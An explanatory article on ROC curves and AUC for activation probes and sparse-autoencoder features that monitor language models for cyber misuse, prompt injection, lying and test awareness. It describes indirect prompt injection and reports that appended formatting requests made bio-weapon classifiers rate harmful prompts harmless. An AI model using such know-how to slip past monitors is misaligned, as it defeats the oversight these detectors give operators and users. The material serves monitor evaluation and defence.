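# ROC analysis for detectors that read a language model's internal activations

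## Detectors, scores and the two kinds of error

Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis measures how well a numerical score separates two kinds of case. It grew out of work on radar, and radiologists use it to judge diagnostic tests. Researchers who monitor language models apply it to detectors that read a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Such a detector reduces the activations on one prompt to a single score and flags the prompt when the score passes a threshold. ROC analysis measures how consistently prompts with some property, such as asking for help with a cyber attack, score higher than prompts without it.

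Some of these detectors already run in commercial products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detectors of cyber misuse for its Gemini models. These detectors appeal mostly because they cost little to run. Having a second, equally capable language model check every conversation might double a company's computing bill. A detector adds only the expense of a small classifier, because the monitored model already produces the activations as it answers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving at six orders of magnitude compared with medium-sized language models doing the same job.

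### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. McKenzie and colleagues monitored Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, and used the activations from layer 31. A 200-token prompt gives 200 vectors at that layer, each thousands of numbers long.

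Individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The working hypothesis in the field is that models represent concepts as directions, or weighted combinations of many numbers. Both common ways to build a detector start by computing such a combination.

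A probe is a small classifier that learns its weights from labelled activations. The linear kind multiplies each number in the activation vector x by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and preserves the order of the scores. To find w and b, a researcher collects prompts with and without the property, records the activations on each, and runs logistic regression, which adjusts w and b to bring the first group's scores close to 1 and the second's close to 0. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, treat this as the baseline that more sophisticated methods have to beat. More elaborate probes exist, but *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) deliberately uses linear ones to find errors. A linear probe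 can succeed only if a flat boundary in activation space separates the two groups, so its success is evidence about the activations and depends little on the power of the classifier.

A sparse autoencoder feature gets its weights without any labels. A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, the features, out of a very large stock. Its first layer computes how strongly each feature i is present,

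f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

where ReLU turns negative values into zero, and its second layer tries to rebuild x from those strengths. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt vector and also the total strength of the features in use, and this second penalty drives most strengths to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such networks on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token. One of them was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anyone who wanted a detector for talk of the bridge could take that feature's strength as the score.

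The arithmetic is the same as a probe's apart from the last step. Labels are still needed, though, to pick one feature out of millions and check that it tracks the property. Until that check is done, the name a researcher gives a feature is only a hypothesis. *PEAK* (2026), a study of an image generator, does the check directly by using each chosen feature's activation as the classification score and comparing the scores on prompts for nudity with those on other prompts. Templeton and colleagues found features connected with deception but warn against reading much into this, since representing the concept of lying is different from lying.

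Both formulas give one score per token, but a detector needs one per prompt. The designer can use the last token's score, the mean over all tokens, the maximum, or some weighted average. Published results disagree on which is best. Tillman and Mossing, working on a snapshot of ChatGPT-4o, found that averaging normalised activations over the tokens did substantially worse than using the last token alone. McKenzie and colleagues found the mean among their best options and the last token consistently poor. They were detecting "high-stakes" conversations, which might lead to significant harm, and they suggest that this property often depends on every token of the exchange. The two studies differ in their models, data and details of averaging, so both results may be right. The method of combining scores is still part of the detector, since two detectors with identical weights can give the same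 prompt quite different scores if they use different methods.

A toy case makes this concrete. One of the example passages in Tillman and Mossing's paper is "Bob punches Joe". Suppose a detector of violent content receives it, and suppose that each activation has two numbers instead of thousands. The weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and the constant b is −0.6. (All of these values are invented.)

| Token | Activation | Weighted sum |
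|---|---|---|
| Bob | (0.2, 1.0) | −0.20 |
| punches | (2.4, 0.5) | 3.35 |
| Joe | (1.0, 0.6) | 1.20 |

The mean of the weighted sums is 1.45. Adding the constant gives 0.85, and the sigmoid turns that into a score of 0.70. The detector raises a flag if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8. When it raises a flag, the operator's software can block the request or pass it on for closer review. If the designer had taken the maximum over tokens instead of the mean, the score would have been 0.94, and the detector would have raised a flag at either threshold.

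### Four outcomes

To test a detector, a researcher needs a set of positives (prompts that have the property) and a set of negatives (prompts that lack it), with labels that do not come from the detector. Suppose there are 50 of each and the threshold is 0.5. Each prompt then falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and which side of the threshold its score falls on.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
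|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 42 true positives | 8 false negatives | 50 |
| Negatives | 6 false positives | 44 true negatives | 50 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives the detector flags, here 42 out of 50, or 84%. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and machine-learning writers often call it recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives the detector flags, here 6 out of 50, or 12%. Some sources give the complements, which are the false negative rate (1 − TPR, or 16%) and specificity (1 − FPR, or 88%).

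Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are positive, 42 out of 48, or 87.5%. It matters most to whoever reviews the flagged prompts. Precision uses counts from both rows of the table, so this figure holds only for a test set that is half positive and would drop if positives were rarer. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the detector classifies correctly, 42 plus 44 out of 100, or 86%.

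Accuracy counts a false negative and a false positive as the same mistake, but the two seldom do equal harm. In the cyber work at Google DeepMind, a false negative may help an attacker, while a false positive hinders a legitimate customer, often someone doing defensive security work whose questions closely resemble an attacker's. When setting their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary, unrelated requests. McKenzie and colleagues consider a system in which a flag only sends the conversation to a checker that uses more computing, so a false positive wastes some computing and the user never notices.

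The operator can trade one error for the other without touching the detector. Suppose the hundred invented prompts have these scores:

| Score | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | 30 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 6 | 13 |
| below 0.2 | 2 | 31 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the four cells above. Two other thresholds give different results from the same scores:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Precision | Accuracy |
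|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 2% | 97% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 12% | 87.5% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 38% | 72% | 79% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes five of the six false alarms but loses twelve true detections, including "Bob punches Joe". Lowering it to 0.2 instead catches six more positives but adds thirteen false alarms. Reducing both kinds of error would require a better score, not a different threshold, because raising the threshold can only remove flags and lowering it can only add them.

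The last column shows why a single accuracy figure cannot describe a detector. At thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 the accuracy is 79%, or 21 mistakes in 100 prompts. At 0.8 the detector misses 20 violent prompts and raises one false alarm, while at 0.2 it misses two and raises 19. An operator who wanted one of these and got the other would have a useless monitor and could not tell from the accuracy figure.

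### Where ROC analysis came from

Radar and sonar operators faced the same trade-off when picking weak signals out of noise. After the Second World War, the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan studied how people do this (Acoustics Today, 2015). That work led to signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a noisy measurement contains a signal. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, credits the full theory to a report by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who may also have been the first to propose the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) as a description of a detection system. A competing but less well documented account dates the first ROC plots to before and during the war. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* repeats this account, but only as something that "history tells", and does not explain how the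 engineers made the plots.

Psychologists adopted the theory almost immediately. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Spike Tanner brought the Michigan ideas into psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, and he, David Green and John Swets developed them into a general account of how people detect and discriminate sounds and other stimuli. Psychologists had to deal with response bias. A listener who always answers "yes" is right on every trial with a faint tone, however poor their hearing, and only the trials without a tone reveal the bias. By comparing hits with false alarms, an experimenter can separate how well someone hears from how readily they say yes. The threshold of an activation detector corresponds to that readiness.

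Lusted brought the method into radiology in 1971, as *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists’ performance by visual search task* records. A review for radiologists, *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), gives an example close to the toy case above. Chest radiographs of 70 patients with a lung nodule, 34 malignant and 36 benign, are rated from 1 (definitely benign) to 5 (definitely malignant). A doctor can set the minimum rating that counts as positive at 2, 3, 4 or 5. The same radiographs therefore give four pairs of sensitivity and specificity, and one pair is not enough to describe the test.

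Pattern recognition, the forerunner of machine learning, adopted signal detection theory very early, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. Spackman later wrote a workshop paper for machine-learning researchers that recommended the theory's tools for evaluating learning programs, and Fawcett published a widely read introduction for the same audience in 2006. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (2020) cites both.

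ROC analysis helps people who monitor language models compare detectors whose scores come in different units. A probe with a sigmoid gives a number between 0 and 1, while the strength of a sparse autoencoder feature has no fixed upper limit, so comparing them at one shared threshold would be meaningless. The researcher who builds a detector also often doesn't know how serious a false alarm will be for the people who end up running it. It therefore makes sense to compute TPR and FPR at every threshold and choose one later. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve in a single number, which is 0.5 for scores no better than chance and 1.0 for perfect separation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) notes that one measure covering every threshold makes classifiers easier to compare.

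Readers mostly see the AUC reported as a number without explanation. *D-Scope* (2026), another study of an image generator, reports an AUC of 0.980 for one sparse autoencoder feature as a detector of nudity. The study fixed the choice of feature before testing it on 118 new images, 35 positive and 83 negative. A reader will want to know how 118 feature strengths produce an AUC of 0.980. They may also wonder what a value of 1.00 would have meant, since a perfect score on 118 images could reflect a perfect detector, an easy test or some luck. And they will ask whether the figure would have changed with 83 positives and 35 negatives, or with the far rarer positives that a monitor may meet in daily use.

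## Assembling the positive and negative prompts

An AUC compares a detector's scores on two groups of prompts, so what it measures depends on which groups are chosen. For instance, the nudity feature in the *D-Scope* study would probably get a higher AUC if the negatives were pictures of mountains than if they were pictures of people in swimwear.

### Defining the label

A researcher must first decide which property makes a prompt positive. It may be a property of the model's input (the user asks for help with a cyber attack), its output (the answer is a lie), or its future behavior (it will get the sum wrong). A detector that is excellent at detecting one of these can be useless for another, even on the same prompts.

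*The Knowing-Saying Gap*, from August 2026, shows this with a single probe. Its dataset has 1,400 worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps. The researchers corrupted 900 of these solutions by replacing the answer to one step with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large or in the wrong unit. They trained linear probes on the activations of five small Llama and Qwen variants to tell clean contexts from corrupted ones. The best probe for each variant reached an AUC between 0.985 and 0.997. The researchers then tested, on the corrupted problems alone, whether the probe's score predicted that the error would spoil the model's final answer. The AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. A probe can give high scores to all corrupted contexts, whether or not the model recovers.

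The second result applies only to this probe, which had learned to find errors. A probe trained on failures might do better. The failure label is also strict, because a problem is positive only if the model solves it from the clean context and fails from the corrupted one. The four variants without extended reasoning solved 23–31% of the clean problems, so most problems could never have been positives. Still, anyone who installed this probe to warn of wrong answers because it scored 0.99 would have a monitor that detects errors in the context instead.

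Detectors of prompt injection have the same ambiguity. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as an email account or a bank's transfer system. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent may follow them instead of its user's request. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, label a moment positive if the agent has just read injected text, whether or not the agent obeys it. With the attack template they studied most closely, the agents obeyed in only 9–30% of runs, so even a detector that matched these labels perfectly would mostly flag attacks that fail.

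A definition must also make clear how to label borderline cases. Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that tells the agent to do something other than what its user requested. An email request for colleagues to bring their laptops to a workshop is therefore a negative, although it reads like an instruction.

### Choosing the negatives

Suppose the detector should find prompts in which the user asks for medical advice. The negative prompts can come from several sources, and what a high AUC means depends on the source.

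| Negatives | Example | What a high AUC supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | A recipe for lentil soup | The scores separate medical requests from text in general. |
| Same topic | "When did insulin first go on sale?" | The scores reflect more than medical vocabulary, perhaps only the phrasing of a request. |
| Matched pairs | A positive prompt with only the request changed | The scores respond to that change. |
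| Hard negatives | A request for advice about a sick pet | The scores follow the definition where it is easiest to get wrong. |

Matched pairs were already used to test language models' grammar. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces their systematic use for this purpose to Marvin and Linzen in 2018, who compared sentences that differ in a single feature, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. A later benchmark, BLiMP, has 67,000 such pairs.

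Kale and Vishwanath measured how much the choice of negatives matters. The usual test of an injection probe takes its negatives from other moments in the same attacked runs, either before the injection arrives or some time after it. On that test, standard probes on six open models had a median AUC of 0.99. But a classifier given only seven numbers, such as the step count and the length of the latest tool output, and no activations, reached 0.91–0.98. Position and length were shortcuts, features that correlate with the label but are not the property of interest.

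The researchers then paired each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. The median AUC fell to 0.87, and at a threshold of 0.5 the standard probes flagged 80% of the twins. They flagged 98% of look-alikes, which keep the attack's formatting, including the forged signature, but contain a harmless notice, such as one about a rescheduled meeting.

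Adding twins and look-alikes to the training negatives raised the AUC against twins to 0.98 and cut false alarms to 17% on twins and 11% on look-alikes. Each kind of negative mainly stopped the detector from using the shortcut it targeted. Adding only twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut false alarms on twins only to 45%, so extra harmless data helped much less when it didn't match the attacks.

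When two properties usually occur together, a researcher can include prompts with every combination of them. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes that supposedly detect whether a model is being tested. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions, which have rigid layouts, and casual chat messages. Devbunova added chat messages that a language model had rewritten in the format of benchmark questions, and test prompts in a casual style, taken from the opening lines of a dialogue test set. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

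| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual layout | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, casual layout | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the layout. The second column is harder to interpret because the casual "tests" all come from one dataset, and little in an opening line of dialogue marks it as a test. The retrained probe may therefore be recognising that dataset. Devbunova calls the group of casual "tests" an approximation.

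Matching the prompts on one feature can also make them differ on another. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions twice, with the model acting once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona such as a flat-earther. The true answers all came with one kind of system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and the false ones with the other, so the label could be read from the system prompt alone. The researchers therefore put both answers after the persona's prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's AUC dropped from 0.901 to 0.328, and another's from 0.862 to 0.438. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe usually ranks true and false answers the wrong way round, which losing a clue can't explain by itself. In the new pairs, the true answer goes against the persona's instructions and is also less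 likely to be what the model would write. The researchers suspect that the probes had been tracking obedience or likelihood. The AUC of a probe that they trained on examples where truth and obedience conflict fell only from 0.980 to 0.976.

The test should still include ordinary traffic. When Kale and Vishwanath tested their probes on unfamiliar applications, with each threshold set to flag 1% of the application's normal tool outputs, the standard probes caught a median 87% of successful attacks and the probes trained on matched negatives caught 74%. An operator could reasonably prefer the standard probe there, despite its shortcut, as long as attackers and users keep behaving as they did in the test. Pooling matched pairs and real traffic into one AUC would obscure two different results, since matched pairs are better evidence of what a detector responds to and real traffic is better evidence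 of how it will perform in deployment.

### Ten pairs for medical advice

The small set below pairs positive and negative prompts for the medical detector. A prompt is positive if the user asks what to do about a person's health, or whether something is medically safe or serious. The negatives in the first five pairs are medical prompts that don't ask for either of these, and the negatives in the last five ask the same kind of question as the positives about a non-medical topic.

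| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | My son has a fever of 39. What should I give him? | My son has a fever of 39. What is that in Fahrenheit? |
| 2 | My knee swells up when I run. Should I rest it? | My knee swells up when I run. How do I say that in Spanish? |
| 3 | I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen too? | I take warfarin. Where does the name come from? |
| 4 | I have a rash on my arm. Which cream should I use? | I have a rash on my arm. Write my boss a note about it. |
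| 5 | Mum takes insulin twice a day. Can she skip one? | Mum takes insulin twice a day. How many doses is that a year? |
| 6 | My back aches after a day's work. What should I change? | My laptop overheats after a day's work. What should I change? |
| 7 | I have a headache that won't go away. Who should I see? | I have a tax bill that won't go away. Who should I see? |
| 8 | Is it safe to fly with an ear infection? | Is it safe to fly with a lithium battery? |
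| 9 | My hands shake in the morning. Is that serious? | My car shakes in the morning. Is that serious? |
| 10 | My baby has stopped eating. What should I do? | My cat has stopped eating. What should I do? |

The AUC is the share of all positive–negative pairings in which the positive has the higher score, with a tie counted as half. Consider a crude detector that scores 1 for any mention of human health and 0 otherwise. Against ten soup recipes its AUC is 1.00. Here, all ten positives score 1, but so do the first five negatives. Of the 100 pairings it wins 50 and ties 50, which gives 0.75. A detector that scores 1 for any request for advice also gets 1.00 against the recipes and 0.75 here, because it ties on the other five negatives. Had all ten negatives been of the first kind, the second detector would have scored 1.00 again, and nobody would have noticed that it flags questions about tax.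 (Twenty prompts are far too few to measure a real detector, but they are enough to expose these two.)

### Traces of how the prompts were made

Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so researchers often generate them, but the method of generation can introduce patterns that correlate with the label. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team reported an example in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless questions about biological weapons. Some of the classifiers took sparse autoencoder features as inputs, so the team could look up what each heavily weighted feature was active on. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on formatting requests, such as a demand for 2,000 words with italic headers. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts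 in three of the synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless.

The team added each of three formatting requests to the end of 300 harmful prompts, making 900 prompts. The classifiers rated almost all of these harmless, including the classifier trained on raw activations, whose weights would not have shown the problem as clearly. When the team removed the feature and retrained, performance fell on most of the synthetic test sets but stayed the same on the one called "human". The trace had been raising scores on those synthetic sets. Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as a preliminary report to colleagues, and it is now two years old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model.

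Devbunova found a different kind of trace, an "Answer:" field already filled in in some of the rewritten chat messages. The share of multiple-choice rewrites that the standard probe classified as tests rose from 55–70% before the clean-up to 94–95% after it. The leftover text had been hiding the effect of the layout, so a trace can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

Positive and negative prompts sometimes differ by design in a superficial cue that a detector can use. EleutherAI, a research group, trained models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and by an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob", then looked for detectors that could tell the two modes apart. A detector could get a perfect score by picking up only the name. The group's original method did significantly worse in later work that used many names of each kind and kept the test names out of the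 training data.

Positives and negatives should be produced in the same way, so if a language model rewrites the positives, it should rewrite the negatives too, with the same instructions. Length needs a separate check. Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the chat messages 113, so Devbunova divided the questions into 30 length bands and drew an equal number of messages from each. Some differences are unavoidable. For example, the corrupted sums in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* have to contain a wrong number, and its size or unit could be a clue to the label.

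### Splitting the data

Researchers use the prompts for up to four purposes. They fit the probe's weights on training data, make choices such as the layer or feature on selection data, set the threshold on calibration data, and compute the result they report on test data. Using the same prompt for two of these purposes tends to make the detector look better than it is.

All paraphrases of a prompt pair, both positive and negative, need to go into the same side of the split between training and test data. Suppose a language model writes twenty paraphrases of the fever pair. If the prompts are split at random, some paraphrases will land in the training data and some in the test data, and a probe that has only learned the wording of the fever question will do well on both. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* compared a random split with one that kept every version of a problem in the same fold, and the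 AUC differed by at most 0.003. The leak did no harm there, but the researchers had to run both procedures to know that.

Kale and Vishwanath split the training and test data by user task, attacker task, and the sentences used in the look-alikes. One clean moment can serve as the twin of several attacks, so they also dropped test attacks whose twin had appeared in training. But their benchmark uses the same attacker bank account throughout the banking application, so a probe might recognise the account number. Holding out whole applications is a stricter test. The median AUC against twins was 0.98 in applications seen in training and 0.92 in held-out ones, and the second figure is the relevant one for using the probe on a different product.

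It is easy to forget to set aside separate data for choosing the detector's layer. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of whether activations predict correct answers, keeps all attempts at one problem in the same fold, but it chooses the layer with the highest AUC using the same scores it reports. If thirty layers all had a true AUC of 0.70 and independent chance errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest measured AUC would be about 0.76. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but it always favours the detector. Kale and Vishwanath avoid this inflation by choosing the layer on a fifth of the training data, set aside for that purpose.

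Splitting the data can also introduce a difference between the training and test sets. EleutherAI trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. In one dataset, the answer was "true" for more than 95% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 95% of the hard ones.

### Doubtful labels

In the tenth medical pair, the question about the cat is a negative under the definition above, but a second labeller might well call veterinary advice medical. A sharper definition settles that case, but it may not help with deception, where people disagree about what the model was doing.

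In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be executing a trained reflex. Other test cases look more like fiction. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in character, with stage directions, and assured the President that all was well. Under MASK's rules that answer is dishonest, but the model may have been writing a character who lies rather than lying itself. A prompt can also change what a model believes, if "believes" is the right word. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it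 was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to this so firmly that they think its claim to be Qwen may count as honest.

They considered taking labels from the model's written reasoning, where it sometimes states an intention to deceive. They regard this as sound for current models but incomplete, because it labels any deception the model doesn't write about as honest. A detector that only picks up talk about deceiving would then appear to detect deception. Fine-tuning a belief into the model doesn't solve the labeling problem either, since someone still has to check that the model holds the belief.

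Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant. They sampled five answers to each question, discarded questions on which the assistant was wrong, and reviewed the responses by hand. By this standard, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. Smith and colleagues would doubt that this is deception, and von Klinski and colleagues say it isn't a clear case. They include it because the user reads the same falsehood whether or not this counts as deception. The label is reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's intent. A high AUC on it is therefore evidence that a detector finds known falsehoods, but doesn't test whether it finds strategic deception.

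Simple arithmetic shows what wrong labels do to the AUC. Let a be the share of labelled positives that are really negatives, and b the share of labelled negatives that are really positives. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then on average

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

Wrong labels lower a good detector's measured AUC. If one label in a pair is wrong, both items are really the same kind, so the detector's ranking matches the labels only half the time on average. If both labels are wrong, a correct ranking counts as an error and an incorrect one counts as correct. With a tenth of each group mislabelled, a perfect detector has a measured AUC of 0.90, and a detector whose true AUC is 0.90 has a measured AUC of 0.82. In the medical set, if the cat question ought to be a positive, then b is 0.1 and a perfect detector's expected AUC is 0.95.

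Labelling mistakes that depend on the detector's scores can raise the AUC. If the labeller and the detector rely on the same cue, such as the word "deceive" in the model's reasoning, they will agree even where both are wrong. If some labels are doubtful and the AUC is still 1.00, the detector has reproduced any mistakes in them and has probably learned the labeller's cue.

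## From activations to a ROC curve and its area

A ROC curve needs one score and one label for each test item, so a researcher must first choose how to combine the scores of a prompt's tokens into one.

### One score per prompt

Published comparisons of the last token, the mean and the maximum may disagree partly because these methods respond differently to length. The mean dilutes a short signal. If an attacker plants a ten-token instruction in a 2,000-token web page, and this raises the weighted sum on each of those ten tokens by 5, the mean rises by only 0.025. The maximum suits that attack much better, but it produces more false alarms as prompts get longer. Suppose one harmless token in a thousand scores above the threshold and, as a rough approximation, tokens are independent. A harmless prompt of 200 tokens then triggers the detector 18% of the time, and one of 2,000 tokens 86% of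 the time. If the positives in a test set are longer than the negatives, the maximum will partly separate the two groups even with random weights.

Reading only the last token avoids both problems, provided the model has carried the relevant information forward to that position, but for some questions it apparently hasn't. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) studies language models fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. One of these oracles had to explain why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it had only the last token's activations, and 2.10 when it had those of the last 50 tokens.

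A fourth option, attention pooling, leaves the choice to training:

score = Σ_t a_t (v · x_t), where a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ_s exp(q · x_s)

Here x_t is the activation vector at token t, v serves as the probe's weights, and q determines how much each token counts. If q is zero, every token counts equally and the score is the mean of the token scores. If q is a large multiple of v, the highest-scoring token counts for nearly all of the score, which is then close to the maximum.

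The pooling method can change the result of a comparison between detectors. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares probes on sparse autoencoder features with probes on raw activations. When both used only the last token, the feature probes won on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the feature probes used each feature's maximum over all tokens and the raw-activation probes still used the last token. It fell to 8.7% when both sides could choose between last-token and pooled versions, with attention pooling for the raw activations. More than half of the apparent wins had come from letting only the feature probes use the whole prompt.

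The researchers also found that a probe works poorly when applied to the maximum of each raw activation dimension across tokens. In the toy sentence "Bob punches Joe", the three activations were (0.2, 1.0), (2.4, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.6), and the weights were 1.5 and −0.5. The largest weighted sum is 3.35, on "punches". Taking the maximum of each dimension first gives (2.4, 1.0), a mixture of "punches" and "Bob" that the model never computed, and its weighted sum is 3.1. With the mean, the order makes no difference, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages.

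The threshold sweep assumes that a higher score means an example is more likely to be positive, so the score's sign matters. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the most informative feature for telling whether a historical figure is male was active on references to women. Using its activation as the score would rank the men last. Logistic regression solves this by giving the feature a negative weight. Anyone who uses such a feature alone as the detector has to reverse its sign manually before taking a maximum over tokens, because the reversed score is highest on the token where the original was lowest.

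### The sweep

With one score per prompt, drawing the curve takes four steps:

1. Sort all the items by score, highest first.
2. Start at the point (0, 0), where the threshold is above every score and the detector flags nothing.
3. Lower the threshold past the next item. If it is a positive, move up by 1 divided by the number of positives. If it is a negative, move right by 1 divided by the number of negatives.
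4. Repeat until the threshold is below every score. The detector now flags everything, and the curve has reached (1, 1).

In an invented example with ten prompts, the five positives have scores of 9.1, 7.4, 6.8, 5.2 and 3.0, and the five negatives have scores of 6.1, 4.4, 2.7, 1.9 and 0.8. Each step of the ROC curve has length 0.2 because each class has five prompts.

| Threshold passes | Label | Step | FPR | TPR |
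|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 9.1 | positive | up | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 7.4 | positive | up | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 6.8 | positive | up | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 6.1 | negative | right | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5.2 | positive | up | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4.4 | negative | right | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3.0 | positive | up | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2.7 | negative | right | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1.9 | negative | right | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | negative | right | 1.0 | 1.0 |

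The ten prompts give only these eleven operating points. Any threshold between 5.2 and 6.1 flags the same four prompts, so it gives the same point, (0.2, 0.6). Because the FPR can only be a multiple of 0.2, this test can't measure how the detector performs at an FPR of 1%.

The area under the curve consists of five columns, one for each step to the right. Each column is 0.2 wide, and their heights are 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. The heights add up to 4.4, so the AUC is 0.2 × 4.4 = 0.88.

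### The area as a count of pairs

Counting pairs, as with the medical prompts, gives the same area without drawing the curve. Five positives and five negatives make 25 pairs. The negative with a score of 6.1 ranks below three of the positives, the one with 4.4 ranks below four, and the other three rank below all five. That makes 3 + 4 + 15 = 22 correctly ranked pairs out of 25, or 0.88. In the three misranked pairs, the negative at 6.1 outranks the positives at 5.2 and 3.0, and the negative at 4.4 outranks the positive at 3.0.

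Dividing the plot into a grid of 25 cells shows why the two methods agree. Each column corresponds to the negative that moved the curve right across it, and each row to the positive that moved the curve up through it, so each cell represents one pair. A cell lies under the curve exactly when its positive has a higher score than its negative, because the threshold then passes the positive first. Each cell has an area of 1/25, so the area under the curve equals the fraction of pairs that are ranked correctly.

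Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this to radiologists, who had been reporting the area without an intuitive account of what it meant. They built on two earlier results. Green and Swets had shown that the area equals the share of correct answers in an experiment where a person receives two stimuli, one with a signal and one without, and has to say which is which. Bamber had then connected it with a statistic that statisticians already used, under the names of Wilcoxon and of Mann and Whitney, to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than in another. In symbols, for n_P positives with scores p_i and n_N negatives with scores n_j,

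AUC = (1 / (n_P × n_N)) × Σ_i Σ_j S(p_i, n_j)

where S is 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 if the negative has the higher score. The argument makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

For large test sets, we can avoid comparing every pair by ranking all the items from lowest score (1) to highest and adding up the positives' ranks. In the example, these ranks are 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, which add up to 37. If the five positives had the lowest scores, their ranks would be 1 to 5, which add up to 15. Each point above 15 corresponds to one pair in which the positive outranks the negative, so the number of correct pairs, called the Mann–Whitney U statistic, is again 37 − 15 = 22.

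An AUC of 0.88 therefore means that a randomly chosen positive has an 88% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen negative, not that the detector classifies 88% of prompts correctly. In the example, the detector classifies at most eight of the ten prompts correctly at any threshold.

The *D-Scope* study reported an AUC of 0.980 from 118 feature strengths. Its 35 positive and 83 negative images make 2,905 pairs, so the missing 0.020 corresponds to about 58 wrongly ranked pairs. These could all come from one nude image that scored below 58 harmless ones, or from each of the 35 positives scoring below one or two negatives. An operator who wanted to catch every positive would much prefer the second case, but the AUC is the same in both. The AUC also gives equal weight to errors at all false positive rates, so researchers sometimes report a partial area instead for operators who can tolerate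 very few false alarms.

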